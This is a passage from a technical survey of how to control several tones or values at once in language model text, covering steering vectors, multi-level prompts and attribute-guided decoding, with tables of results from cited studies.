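| Casual and empathetic (cosine 0.46) | 2 + 0.46 = 2.46 | 1 + 0.92 = 1.92 | 1.3 : 1 |

Opposed directions increase the difference the person asked for, and overlapping directions reduce it. The invented example is not extreme by this standard. If each concept's strength in the text were proportional to the movement along its direction, the product of the cross-effects divided by the product of the direct effects, (0.8 × 0.6) / (2.0 × 1.0) = 0.24, would equal the square of the cosine between the two vectors. The cosine would then be −0.49, and one vector would be 1.6 times as long as the other.

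Choosing a different layer changes the problem but doesn't remove it. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the directions for the same two tones could be nearly at right angles in one layer and strongly opposed in another.

Some pairs of values can be combined with little interference. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that vectors for the output language and for conciseness are close to orthogonal. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) held an "outgoing" vector at a coefficient of 1 and varied the coefficient of a "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. Each unit increase in the compassionate coefficient changed agreeableness by an average of 5.3 points out of 100, and extraversion by only 0.6. This is good evidence that cross-effects can be small, but it covers only one of the many pairs their ten vectors allow.

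A concept is harder to isolate when it has many closely related concepts. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) describes steering mathematical concepts on texts about a narrower concept within each one. The researchers then had the unsteered model reread the text and measured how strongly each of 136 concepts registered. The steered concept moved more than the related concepts did on average, but its median rank among the 136 was only between 17th and 48th.

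Overlap between steering vectors is only part of the problem. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested the effect of removing it, using writing styles such as formal tone, rhyme and rhetorical questions. For each style, they searched for the layer and coefficient that expressed it most strongly while keeping the text coherent. They then combined the vectors in pairs on two models, with seven and eight billion parameters. One of their methods removes the overlap by subtracting from the second vector the part that points along the first. A judge model scored each style from 0 to 100.

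Combining the vectors lowered the average score by 15.7 points on one model and 28.5 on the other compared with using each vector alone, even with the overlap removed. Across all the combination methods, the drop ranged from 15.7 to 40.1 points, and one style often dominated the other. With four vectors, most methods produced no net expression of the requested styles in summaries and emails.

These drops have more than one cause. Some of the methods average the vectors, which halves each push and explains part of their loss. The overlap-removing method keeps the first vector at full strength, but its outputs scored 37 and 56 out of 100 for coherence, below the 75 that the researchers had required of each vector alone. The combined push was apparently too large for the model to keep writing normally. The test for overlap was also partial, because the method makes no adjustment when two styles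 work best at different layers.

### Effects that bend with the dose

The invented example assumed that every unit of a control has the same effect, which holds for steering vectors only over a limited range. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens. It proves that a concept's probability follows an S-shaped curve as its coefficient grows, with little change at first, then a steep rise, then a plateau. Tests on eleven language models mostly showed the same shape.

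As the coefficient increases, the probability of most individual tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and tokens outside the target concept peak at lower coefficients than tokens within it. A moderate coefficient can therefore make words from a neighbouring concept more likely while a larger one suppresses them, so a control's effect on another value can change sign with its strength. The position of the peak also depends on the prompt, so a coefficient that suits one question may be wrong for the next.

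Measurements by Feng and colleagues show how different the curves can be. Their judge scored each trait from 0 to 100 at four coefficients:

| Trait | −1 | 0 (default) | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
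| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

The first unit of the careless vector adds 81 points and the second only 12, while the first unit of the nervous vector adds 33 and the second 51. A developer who measured one unit and assumed the second would have the same effect would get less carelessness than expected and more nervousness. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) traces such irregularity to the way models represent concepts. Adding a vector has regular effects where the model represents a concept along a straight line, and less predictable effects elsewhere.

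Combining vectors makes a large total shift more likely. Three vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another add up to a shift of length √3, or about 1.7, so coefficients that are safe alone can together exceed the safe range. When Ghasemi and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards humour and sycophancy at once, doubling the calibrated coefficient reduced coherence from 92 to 73 out of 100.

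At still larger strengths, an added vector outweighs everything else, because the model rescales its last hidden state before computing token probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the output then depends only on the vector's direction, not on the prompt. With several vectors, that would be the direction of their sum, which may not correspond to any of the concepts requested. Subtracting a concept can fail in a similar way. In the study of mathematical concepts, pushing strongly away from one of the 136 concepts raised the readings of all of them.

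### Concepts that are already high

Dependable and calm barely respond to a positive coefficient because the model already scores 93.5 and 96.1 on them. Feng and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards these traits. The same vectors work well in the other direction, where a coefficient of −1 lowers dependable by 25 points and calm by 41. Self-interested stays low even at +2, which they attribute to safety training.

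When a target combines several values, a request for equal increases can be impossible to meet even before any vectors interact. If someone asks for a little more calm and a little more sociability, a coefficient of 1 for each raises calm by half a point and sociability by 40 points. Raising the coefficient for calm won't close the gap and will only add to the total push and to the cross-effects on everything else.

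A ceiling can also hide a cross-effect. If the model's default output is already near the maximum for calm, a control for another value that also raises calm appears not to affect it, while one that lowers calm appears to do serious damage. A developer who measures cross-effects only from the default state may therefore find different ones after deliberately lowering a concept. Part of the ceiling may come from the measurement, since a judge that scores the default at 96 out of 100 can record an improvement of at most 4 points.

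Models tuned as assistants often score high on the traits that correspond to benevolence. In the same study, the score for "compassionate" started at 90.8. In the advice on the job abroad, the score for family may be high without any steering, and it may be harder to keep it high while another vector raises ambition.

### Conflicts in the text itself

Some cross-effects would remain even with perfect controls, because some pairs of properties can't both be fully present in the same text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* gives toxicity and sentiment as an example. Toxic text usually has negative sentiment, so a vector that reduces toxicity without changing sentiment would have to produce text that is rare in ordinary writing.

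Concise and expert, the most opposed pair of tones, probably conflict in this way to some extent. The judge's definition of "expert" includes technical vocabulary, references to research and analysis that goes beyond the surface, all of which add length. But Ghasemi and colleagues' rotation raised both tones slightly above their defaults, so a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors doesn't rule out text that gains on both.

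A text that meets a target is the best evidence that the target is possible. If a human writer, or the same model given many attempts, can produce advice that scores 4 for family, 2 for ambition and 1 for tradition, then the control is at fault for missing those scores. If nobody can, no choice of coefficients will help, and the person who set the target has to decide which part of it to give up.

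### Steering one value and measuring the other nineteen

Schwartz's circle of values predicts that pushing a model towards one value will also strengthen the neighbouring values and weaken the opposite ones. *Steering Geometry*, by Abootorabi and colleagues, is the fullest test of this prediction so far, with 20 values and 26,428 examples.

Almost all the examples come from an existing collection of arguments on politics, religion and other subjects, where three people had labelled each argument with the values behind it. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used its supporting premise as the value-supporting answer. A language model wrote the neutral answer. In a manual check of 100 of these neutral answers, 89 were valid. Most of the others still expressed the value or differed too little from the supporting answer.

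The first test checks whether the vectors are arranged as the theory predicts. With 20 values spaced evenly around the circle, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, so their vectors should have a cosine of 0.95, and those of exact opposites a cosine of −1. The researchers computed the predicted and actual cosines for all 190 pairs of values and correlated the two rankings. They did this for seven steering methods. Four compute a vector from differences between the hidden states of supportive and neutral answers. The other three optimise a vector to make the model more likely to give the supportive answer.

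| Method | Works from | Correlation with the circle, base model | Correlation, instruction-tuned model | Gain on the steered value, base model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Hidden states | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Difference of means | Hidden states | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | Hidden states | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | Hidden states | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| BiPO | Behaviour | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
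| OPT | Behaviour | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | Behaviour | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |
| No steering | – | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |

These figures are for Qwen3.5-9B. SAS, the method with the highest correlation, computes its vectors from the features of a sparse autoencoder. OPT raises the steered value about as much as SAS does, but its vectors have almost no relation to the circle, so testing only the steered value would not distinguish them. The correlations split the same way on Llama-3.1-8B, but the three behaviour-optimised methods gained only 6 to 7.5 points, while three of the other four gained 17.6 to 19.9.

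The fit with the circle improved with model size, with the correlation for difference-of-means vectors rising from 0.25 to 0.46 as Qwen3.5 grew from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. The fit weakened after instruction tuning for every steering method. Small differences between the correlations deserve little weight, because the study reports two values for difference-of-means vectors on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.37 in its comparison of models and 0.50 in its comparison of methods.

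Correlated cosines alone don't show that steering one value changes another, so the researchers steered towards each value in turn and tested the model on the other 19, giving 380 ordered pairs. For each pair, they recorded how much more or less often the model chose the supportive answer for the second value. Some vectors are stronger than others, and some values are easier to raise, so they subtracted the average effect of each steered value and of each tested value to leave the effect specific to each pair.

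On Qwen, this remainder declined with distance around the circle for all four methods that work from hidden states. The rank correlation between closeness and average transfer was 0.33 to 0.83 for these methods and 0.08 to 0.20 for the behaviour-optimised ones. On Llama, it was 0.43 to 0.99 for the hidden-state methods and negative for the behaviour-optimised ones, which tended to help opposing values more than neighbouring ones. A low correlation doesn't mean that cross-effects are small, because the behaviour-optimised vectors also changed other values, in ways the theory doesn't help to predict.

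The design limits what a developer can take from these results:

- A negative remainder means that a value rose less than the averages would suggest. It may still have risen.
- The model only chose between two ready-made answers and did not write its own.
- The researchers used 200 examples per value and held out a tenth of them for testing. With 20 questions, one changed answer shifts the accuracy by five points, which makes the overall pattern far more reliable than any single pair.

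The published cosines can't be used directly in the formula for cross-effects either, because Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 vectors before comparing them, which removes whatever the vectors have in common. The original vectors still contain that common part, so steering with five of them adds it five times. It might include a general tendency to take a stand, or traces of the difference between human and machine writing, since people wrote most of the supportive answers and a model wrote the neutral ones. Paraphrasing all the answers left the correlations for difference-of-means vectors almost unchanged, so wording doesn't explain the circle pattern, but that check doesn't measure the common part.

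Examples that appeal to several values may add to the overlap. When the researchers preferred examples with a single label, the correlation for difference-of-means vectors on Qwen fell from 0.46 to 0.32. The correlation for unsteered hidden states also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change of sample may account for part of the drop for the vectors.

### Errors and predicted effects

With the circle, we can separate cross-effects that belong to a value from those that come from the control. The table does this for a vector meant to raise caring, the part of benevolence that best fits "family" in the request about the job abroad. The cosines are based on even spacing around the circle.

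| Change in the output | Prediction | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for all people rises | Rises (neighbour, cosine 0.95) | Predicted |
| Achievement falls | Falls (nearly opposite, cosine −0.95) | Predicted |
| Tradition rises | Rises in the ten-value version (0.81), no change in the 20-value version (0) | Depends on the version |
| Achievement rises as much as caring | Falls | Error, or a push common to all the vectors |
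| The text becomes longer or less formal | None | Error |

Tradition is next to benevolence in the ten-value list, but conformity and humility are between them in the 20-value list. A vector that makes advice more traditional when someone asks for more emphasis on family can therefore count as a success or a failure, depending on the list.

Cross-effects that change with the method are also likely to be errors, because they can't be part of what the concept means. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that, of two methods aimed at the same kind of hallucination in the same model, one made a second kind of hallucination worse and the other reduced it. Other errors come from associations in the training text. Someone who asks for a nervous character hasn't asked for a careless one, but Feng and colleagues found that their vectors for the two traits point in similar directions, probably because descriptions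 of anxiety often mention lapses of attention.

A control can miss its target even when the circle predicts its effect on other values. The circle describes which values tend to go together across many people and arguments, whereas a target vector describes one text. A vector for caring that also lowers achievement matches the average argument about care, but it produces the wrong advice for someone who asked for 4 on family and 2 on ambition.

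## Asking for several strengths in the prompt

A prompt is the first control to try because it needs no training data or access to the model's weights or hidden states, and it works well for single concepts. Labroo and colleagues cite earlier work in which plain prompts often controlled one concept better than methods that change the hidden state. *From Instruction to Output* (2026), a survey of prompting, likewise describes it as effective for one dimension of style at a time, such as formality. But instructions in a prompt can interfere with each other, as steering vectors can. According to the survey, when a prompt sets several dimensions at once, the instructions often conflict and the output favours one dimension over the others.

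### Writing a level into a prompt

In the request about the job abroad, ambition had a target of 2 out of 4. A prompt can express that level in several ways:

| Format | Wording for ambition | What the model has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered level | "Ambition: 2/4, where 0 means none and 4 means as much as possible" | How much ambition a 2 is |
| Described level | "Ambition: 2/4. Career advancement can settle a close call but can't outweigh serious harm to the family" | What to do in cases the description leaves out |
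| Phrase | "The user moderately values success" | What "moderately" means |
| Example texts | Three statements from people who give success moderate weight | Which features of the statements matter |

Labroo and colleagues used numbered levels in their prompt, asking for a text with, for example, humour at level 2/4 and persuasiveness at level 4/4. The prompt defines only the two ends of the scale, so the model has to infer levels 1, 2 and 3. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, describe such instructions as the most common way for interactive tools to set an intensity. Without a scale, people resort to vague corrections such as "not that concise".

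Kim and colleagues used phrases for the strengths. Their prompt asks the model to answer as a person who "strongly values" (+2), "slightly values" (+1), "slightly rejects" (−1) or "strongly rejects" (−2) something, giving the value's definition instead of its name. The scale has no level for indifference, which makes it awkward for the job request, where the person wanted tradition to hardly come up. "Slightly values" would bring tradition into the advice, and "slightly rejects" would make the advice critical of it.

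The same researchers also tested example texts. They took three short texts from the matching part of their scored collection, presented them as things the user had written or agreed with, and asked the model to infer the user's values and how strongly the user held them. For justice, "reporting a cheater in college" scores 4.1 and could illustrate level +1, while firing people who refuse a vaccine scores −4.4 and could illustrate −1. Examples avoid the question of what "slightly" means, but they also introduce other concerns. A text about vaccines, for instance, is also about health and personal freedom. In the tests, values that had moved a long way with phrases moved less with example texts, and values that had barely moved shifted a little more.

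Naming a value in the prompt may also change how the text expresses it. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) computed two steering vectors for each of Schwartz's ten values. One came from answers that a model wrote under a prompt such as "You value Stimulation", and the other from answers that expressed the value without one. On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, the vectors from prompted answers raised scores by an average of 2.2 points and the others by 1.7. In freely written answers, scored out of 10, the increases were nearly equal (1.04 and 0.98 points).

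The vectors from prompted answers also produced less varied wording. For achievement, the frequent words included "achievement", "growth" and "goals", while the other vector more often produced "work" and "project". The comparison was between vectors, so it is only indirect evidence about prompts, but it suggests that a prompted text may score high partly because it repeats the value's vocabulary. Han and colleagues also cite earlier findings that explicit instructions make models exaggerate the requested value, which is a particular problem for someone who wants level 2 out of 4.

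### Two concepts that ought to be independent

Labroo and colleagues tested whether models can follow two levels in one prompt, using pairs of concepts that people can easily tell apart: humour and persuasiveness, clarity and politeness, and formality and assertiveness. The main experiments used Llama 3.2-11B, Gemma 3-12B and Qwen3-14B. Each model did three tasks, with 75 inputs per task: arguing for a given claim, continuing a short story, and turning a few items of data, such as a player's name and team, into a sentence or two.

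For each input, the model wrote five texts with the target concept at levels 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 was the judge, and the score is the Spearman correlation between the requested and judged orders. The researchers ran the test in three conditions:

- **Alone:** the prompt mentions only the target concept.
- **Fixed:** the prompt also requests a second concept, at the same level for all five texts. The researchers repeated this for every level of the second concept and averaged the results.
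- **Random:** the prompt requests a second concept at a level drawn separately for each text.

With five texts, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.9. If the text meant to be the funniest ranks second from the bottom and the rest stay in order, the correlation is 0.4.

Llama's control of humour in stories fell from 0.81 when humour was controlled alone to 0.36 when persuasiveness was also held fixed. Qwen's fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. The next table shows the published correlations averaged over the three tasks, first for all six concepts and then without clarity, which behaved differently from the rest.

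| Model | Concepts | Alone | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-11B | All six | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| | Without clarity | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3-12B | All six | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| | Without clarity | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | All six | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| | Without clarity | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Gemma and Qwen were about equally good at controlling one concept, but Gemma's control declined more than twice as much as Qwen's when the prompt named a second. A developer therefore can't choose a model for combined requests by testing it on single ones. The smaller models also differed in how they handled a second concept. In the data task, the four-billion-parameter Gemma's correlation for formality fell from 0.90 when the prompt named only formality to 0.30 when assertiveness was also fixed, while the three-billion-parameter Llama's rose from 0.59 to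 0.72.

Surprisingly, most of the loss occurs between the first two conditions. If a request for persuasiveness made every text less funny by the same amount, the five texts would keep their order and the correlation wouldn't change. The second instruction must therefore have some other effect, such as shrinking the differences between levels or making the model apply them less consistently. The smaller drop from fixed to random is more like an ordinary cross-effect, because in the random condition the second concept's effect differs from text to text.

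The size of the loss also depends on the level of the second concept. In the data task, Gemma's correlation for politeness was 0.97 alone, 0.94 with clarity at level 4 and only 0.42 with clarity at level 0. Its correlation for assertiveness was 0.95 alone, 0.86 with formality at level 4 and 0.28 with formality at level 0. Asking for none of a concept is itself a demanding instruction, and it is hard to show five recognizable degrees of politeness in a text with no clarity at all. However, level 0 isn't always the worst case. In stories, Gemma's correlation for persuasiveness was lower with humour at level 2 (0.56) than with humour at level 0 (0.86).

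Naming a concept in the prompt can also introduce it into the text. When the prompt asked Llama for an argument about online privacy with humour at level 0 and set no other concept, the model wrote a sober paragraph. When the prompt also asked for persuasiveness at level 3, the model compared online tracking to the television show *Big Brother*, "minus the cool prize money", although humour was still set to 0. Someone who wants no humour may do better to leave the word out, but the prompt then does nothing to prevent jokes.

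Clarity needs separate treatment because the models sometimes couldn't control it even alone. The correlation was −0.02 for Llama's arguments, and in the data task it was 0.21 for Llama and 0.15 for Gemma. Adding politeness to Llama's arguments changed the correlation only to 0.02, but this doesn't show that the two concepts are independent, because there was no control to lose. Stories give better evidence, since Gemma controlled clarity well alone (0.92) and poorly with politeness fixed (0.35). The weak results may occur because these models write clearly by default, so the lower levels require them to write badly on purpose. Leaving clarity out raises the averages for all three models, but the drop remains.

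The researchers compared the alone and fixed conditions separately for each model, task and concept. Control was significantly worse with the second concept in 48 of the 54 comparisons. Five of the six exceptions were for Qwen, including humour in stories, and the other was for Llama's clarity in arguments. The researchers did not correct for running 54 tests, but chance alone would produce only about three significant results.

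Spearman correlation measures only order, so the study gives good evidence that combined prompts often fail, but weaker evidence that Qwen's texts reached the requested levels.

### Values that resist being lowered

Values differ from humour and clarity because many models' training favours some values over others. Kim and colleagues tested ten models on 500 questions, limiting answers to 100 words. They steered the models towards 32 targets, including Schwartz's values, moral foundations, duties and human rights. Their ranking-based evaluator scored each answer from −10 to 10.

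The models fell into three groups:

| Response to the prompts | Models |
|---|---|
| Weak | Phi-4, Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Moderate | Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral 3.1 Small |
| Strong | Grok 4, Gemma-3-27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4-32B |

The groups differ most on negative targets. When the prompt described someone who strongly rejects benevolence or universalism, the scores of Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet stayed close to their defaults, while the strong group's scores fell substantially. Gemma-3-27B was also the judge, so its place in the strong group is less certain than the other models'.

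One question asked whether to give a large sum to charity or spend it on a long-awaited luxury. The prompt described a person who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them. Grok 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the money. Claude 4 Sonnet declined to play the part. Phi-4 proposed splitting the money between the two, and Qwen3-32B gave it to charity with a confused justification.

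A low steering gain can therefore have different causes. Refusals became more common as targets became more negative, and Claude 4 Sonnet had particularly high refusal rates for benevolence and universalism. Phi-4 rarely refused on those two values, but its output barely changed. Rewording a request may help if a model misreads it or follows it only weakly, but a refusal that comes from safety training is a deliberate limit.

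The values also differed in how much prompting could move them. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Prompting raised Hedonism and most of the rights but was less effective at lowering them. Security mostly moved downwards because its default was already high. Many of Schwartz's values and the duties moved well in both directions.

Some of this resistance depends on the wording. In four cases, the researchers replaced a value's name with the names of two narrower or neighbouring values and gave those the same target.

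| Value | Named in the prompt instead | Lowering: direct | Lowering: indirect | Raising: direct | Raising: indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Caring, dependability | −3.3 | −3.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Conformity | Rules, interpersonal conformity | 4.7 | −1.7 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Face | Power, security | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Humility | Conformity, benevolence | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5.9 |

When the prompt asked for answers from a person who rejects "conformity", the answers still supported conformity, with a score of 4.7. The score fell to −1.7 when the prompt split the value into conformity to rules and conformity to other people's expectations. The narrower descriptions may have made it clearer what to oppose. Splitting humility had the opposite effect, so splitting a value is worth trying but doesn't always help.

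### Two and five values at once

Kim and colleagues then put two values in the same prompt. They asked the model to express both strongly (+2, +2), express one more strongly than the other (+2, +1 and +1, +2), or strongly reject both (−2, −2). The pairs from Schwartz's theory included neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, and opposed values, such as power and universalism.

Similar values, such as benevolence and universalism, combined roughly as requested. Changing the request from (+2, +1) to (+1, +2) shifted the balance between the two scores in the intended direction. This shift is better evidence of control than a rise in both scores, because a prompt for benevolence alone would probably raise universalism too.

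Opposed values traded off, and the models tended to favour one of them. The clearest case was a request to reject both conformity and hedonism, where one value often fell sharply while the other fell much less or rose slightly. Schwartz's theory predicts this, since someone who rejects rules and restraint is usually assumed to care more about pleasure. But the request isn't contradictory, because a person can dislike both convention and self-indulgence.

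Each five-value prompt set one value at +2, two at +1, one at −1 and one at −2, and the researchers rotated which value received which level. The value at +2 largely determined the result. Negative targets mostly weakened a value without making the answer oppose it. When universalism was at +2 and benevolence at −2, the universalism target usually had the stronger effect, and benevolence ended up closer to neutral than to rejection. A value in mild tension with the one at +2 could even weaken when the researchers asked for more of it, as conformity did when universalism was at +2.

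The job request also pairs a strong value with a weaker one that conflicts with it. If the pattern carries over, the advice will stress family as requested but give ambition too little weight. Raising the number for ambition might compensate, but the number would no longer match the strength the person wants, and the right correction would have to be found by measurement.

The format of the test may have strengthened this dominance. One of the five-value prompts described a person who strongly values pleasure, weakly values success and influence, weakly rejects independence and strongly rejects novelty. The researchers published six models' answers to the choice between charity and the luxury, and all six kept the luxury. The weaker values appeared only in the reasons. Gemma-3-27B's answer, for example, included the reason that a new sound system would bring a little recognition. In a short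 answer to a question with two options, the strongest value decides the outcome and the others can affect little more than the explanation. Longer advice that discusses several options has more room for a moderate value.

The five-value scores are also averages over models, so one model could follow such prompts well without the scores showing it. Because the results are steering gains, even good results for similar pairs show only that the proportions were about right.

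### Better wording, more attempts and longer conversations

Chang and colleagues found three additions to the prompt ineffective against these failures: an instruction to change nothing else, specific advice on how to change an attribute, and a request that the model explain its edits. They tested these additions on 2,048 requests to rewrite a text. Each request asked the model to change three of the four measured attributes, such as formality or length, and leave the fourth as it was.

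Median miscalibration fell from 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.46 in the 70-billion-parameter version, so the larger model came closer to the requested amount of change. But side effects remained high for every model, and the lowest score was 0.72 out of a possible 1, from Llama 3.3-70B.

These three studies tested only models released in 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, so the results don't establish how well models released in 2026 follow several levels at once. Llama and Qwen differed so much that a developer would need to repeat the test on the model they plan to use.

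Although better wording didn't help, Chang and colleagues reduced the error by having models answer the same request many times and keeping the answer closest to the target. The models could therefore often produce a suitable text but didn't do so reliably. One comparison used 128 attempts per request. The formulas that scored these texts took almost no compute, but scoring values requires a judge model. Scoring 128 pieces of advice on three values, with three rankings for each score, would take 1,152 calls to the judge. The judge would also tend to have overrated the selected text, so a developer should check it with a different judge.

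Prompts also lose their effect over a long conversation. Kim and colleagues set benevolence to +2 or −2 in the first turn, then asked Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B a series of questions over 100 turns without mentioning the level again. In both cases the scores drifted back towards neutral, slightly faster after the negative instruction. In a long conversation about the job abroad, the model's answers could start with the requested emphasis on family and gradually lose it. Repeating the levels in every turn might prevent this, but the experiment didn't test that.

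## Combining attribute scorers while the text is generated

A prompt states the target once and relies on the model to keep to it. An older family of methods, called controllable text generation, uses a second scorer to guide the text towards each wanted attribute (the field's word for a concept). Most date from 2020 to 2024. Researchers developed them largely on small models such as GPT-2 and tested them on sentiment, topic and toxicity, not on values.

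### Multiplying next-token probabilities

The basic method is weighted decoding. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier on unfinished texts. It reads the text so far plus one candidate token and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, for example formality. The software runs it on the 200 likeliest next tokens and computes, for each token *x*:

*P*(*x* given attribute *a*) ∝ *P*(*x*) × *P*(*a* given the text so far and *x*)

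The formula is Bayes' rule, and the sign ∝ means that the software rescales the products so that they sum to 1. The classifier's ability to look ahead matters. In a text on space, for example, the method produced the phrase "mysterious ship", although "ship" wasn't on its list of space words, because the phrase leads easily to a mention of Earth.

For several attributes, the software multiplies by each classifier's probability. This is correct only if the attributes are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the text so far, having one doesn't change the probability of having another. Yang and Klein's test with verse roughly met this condition. They asked for second lines of couplets with the right metre and rhyme and a sentence ending, and 44% of the lines had all three, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for the unmodified model. Neighbouring values on Schwartz's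 circle don't meet the condition. A sentence about looking after one's parents raises the scores for both benevolence and tradition, so the product counts the same evidence twice.

Lin and Riedl (2021), in *Plug-and-Blend*, added a weight for each attribute by extending an earlier weighted-decoding method called GeDi. They raised each classifier's probability to a power:

*P*(*x*) × *P*(*a*₁ given the text so far and *x*)^*ω*₁ × *P*(*a*₂ given the text so far and *x*)^*ω*₂

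An exponent of 0 turns an attribute off, and a larger exponent gives its classifier more weight. Yang and Klein had considered a similar strength setting but left it out because the result no longer follows from Bayes' rule. The theory therefore can't be used to predict how an exponent of 2 should change the text.

An invented example shows how the weights can fail. Suppose the person with the job offer abroad wants family to count twice as much as ambition, and a developer sets the exponents to 2 and 1. The text so far is "Before you decide, think about your", and there are three candidates for the next token:

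| Next token | Model's probability | Family classifier | Ambition classifier | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| parents | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.4 × 0.60² × 0.02 = 0.003 | 3% |
| career | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.4 × 0.50² × 0.95 = 0.095 | 84% |
| plans | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.2 × 0.50² × 0.30 = 0.015 | 13% |

The model almost always writes "career", although family has twice the weight. The family classifier favours "parents" over "career" by a factor of only 1.2, or 1.44 after squaring, while the ambition classifier favours "career" by a factor of 47.5. Family would need an exponent of about 21 to match this. How sharply a classifier separates two tokens depends on its training data and design, not on what the user wants. A developer could rescale the classifiers to be equally confident on average, but their confidence would still vary from token to token.

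The method also has no target strength. Once the advice is plainly about a career, the ambition classifier gives nearly the same high probability whatever token comes next, so multiplying each candidate token's probability by the classifier's output has almost no effect. Steering therefore stops when the classifier is nearly certain to detect ambition, however strong the ambition is by then.

Lin and Riedl tested whether the text followed the weights. They had the system write the same line of a story five times, shifting the weight in steps from one topic to another. In one published example, requests for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% sports, with business making up the rest, produced sentences that a topic classifier scored as 86%, 65%, 84%, 37% and 24% sports. The even split therefore scored almost as high as the request for sports alone. The example still scored 0.8 out of 1 on their measure,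 Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs of sentences in the right order (nine here), subtracts the number in the wrong order (one) and divides by the total. Over many such runs, every pair of topics did better than random order. This is good evidence that raising a topic's weight tends to produce more of that topic, but weak evidence that the amount matches the weight, and the researchers warned that their classifier was too noisy for absolute values to mean much.

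*ECO Decoding* (2025) applies weighted decoding to dialogue. *Merge and Guide* (2025) describes related methods that mix the predictions of models trained on separate rewards. Others use a value function that predicts a score from the hidden state.

### Scoring a whole draft with an energy function

Weighted decoding can't go back and change a token once it is in the text. Energy-based methods avoid this by scoring a complete draft. The energy is a single number that is low when the draft is good:

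*E*(draft) = *w*₁*E*₁(draft) + *w*₂*E*₂(draft) + …

Each attribute has a term in the energy that measures how badly the draft does on it, usually the negative logarithm of a classifier's probability, and another term can measure fluency. The software then searches for a draft with low energy. Mix&Match, for example, repeatedly masks a token, samples a replacement and uses the energy to decide whether to keep it. *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes another method, MUCOCO, which optimizes the language model's own score while treating each attribute as a constraint the draft must satisfy.

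Searching through possible texts is slow. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *MacLaSa*, measured 165 seconds per sentence for Mix&Match and 0.1 seconds for their own method, which is faster because it searches a latent space. An encoder represents each sentence as a point in this space, given by 128 numbers. Classifiers predict the attributes from the point, the software moves the point in the direction that lowers the energy, and a decoder turns the result into text.

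The energy formula has a weight for each attribute, but Ding and colleagues tuned these weights by hand to balance the attributes and correct for uneven classifiers, rather than to represent requested strengths. The formula could target a requested strength with a small change. If each term were the squared difference between the measured and requested intensity, the energy would be lowest at the requested level. The negative logarithm of a classifier's probability has no such minimum because it keeps falling as the probability rises.

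### Joining prefixes and searching for an intersection

A prefix is a set of learned vectors placed before the text, where it works like a prompt written in numbers instead of words. Training adjusts the prefix and leaves the language model unchanged. A developer can train one prefix for positive sentiment and another for business news, then join them end to end or average them.

The attributes often interfere with each other. Gu and colleagues compared prefixes used alone with the better of two ways of combining them. Alone, the business prefix scored 93.5% for topic and the positive prefix scored 90.6% for sentiment. When the prefixes were combined, texts meant to be positive business news scored 87.4% for sentiment but only 41.7% for topic, while texts meant to be positive sports news scored 78.5% for topic but only 41.8% for sentiment. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by always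 giving topic more weight.

They explain this geometrically. Sentences with one attribute form a region in the latent space, and a prefix or classifier trained on that attribute finds roughly the centre of the region. Averaging two centres gives a point halfway between them, but sentences with both attributes may lie elsewhere. In their data, the business sentences came from news articles and the positive ones from film reviews. There may be hardly any real sentences halfway between a typical business article and an enthusiastic review, while cheerful business news lies at the edge of the business region, where sentences are sparse.

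Gu and colleagues search for that edge directly:

1. An encoder turns every training sentence into a point. Its training keeps different attributes of the same kind apart, such as positive and negative, and pulls the centres of the sentiment, topic and toxicity data together, since these come from different sources.
2. The software samples random points and keeps those that are closest on average to all the requested attributes.
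3. For each of these points, it finds the 200 nearest training sentences with the first attribute, the 200 nearest with the second, and so on, and averages each group.
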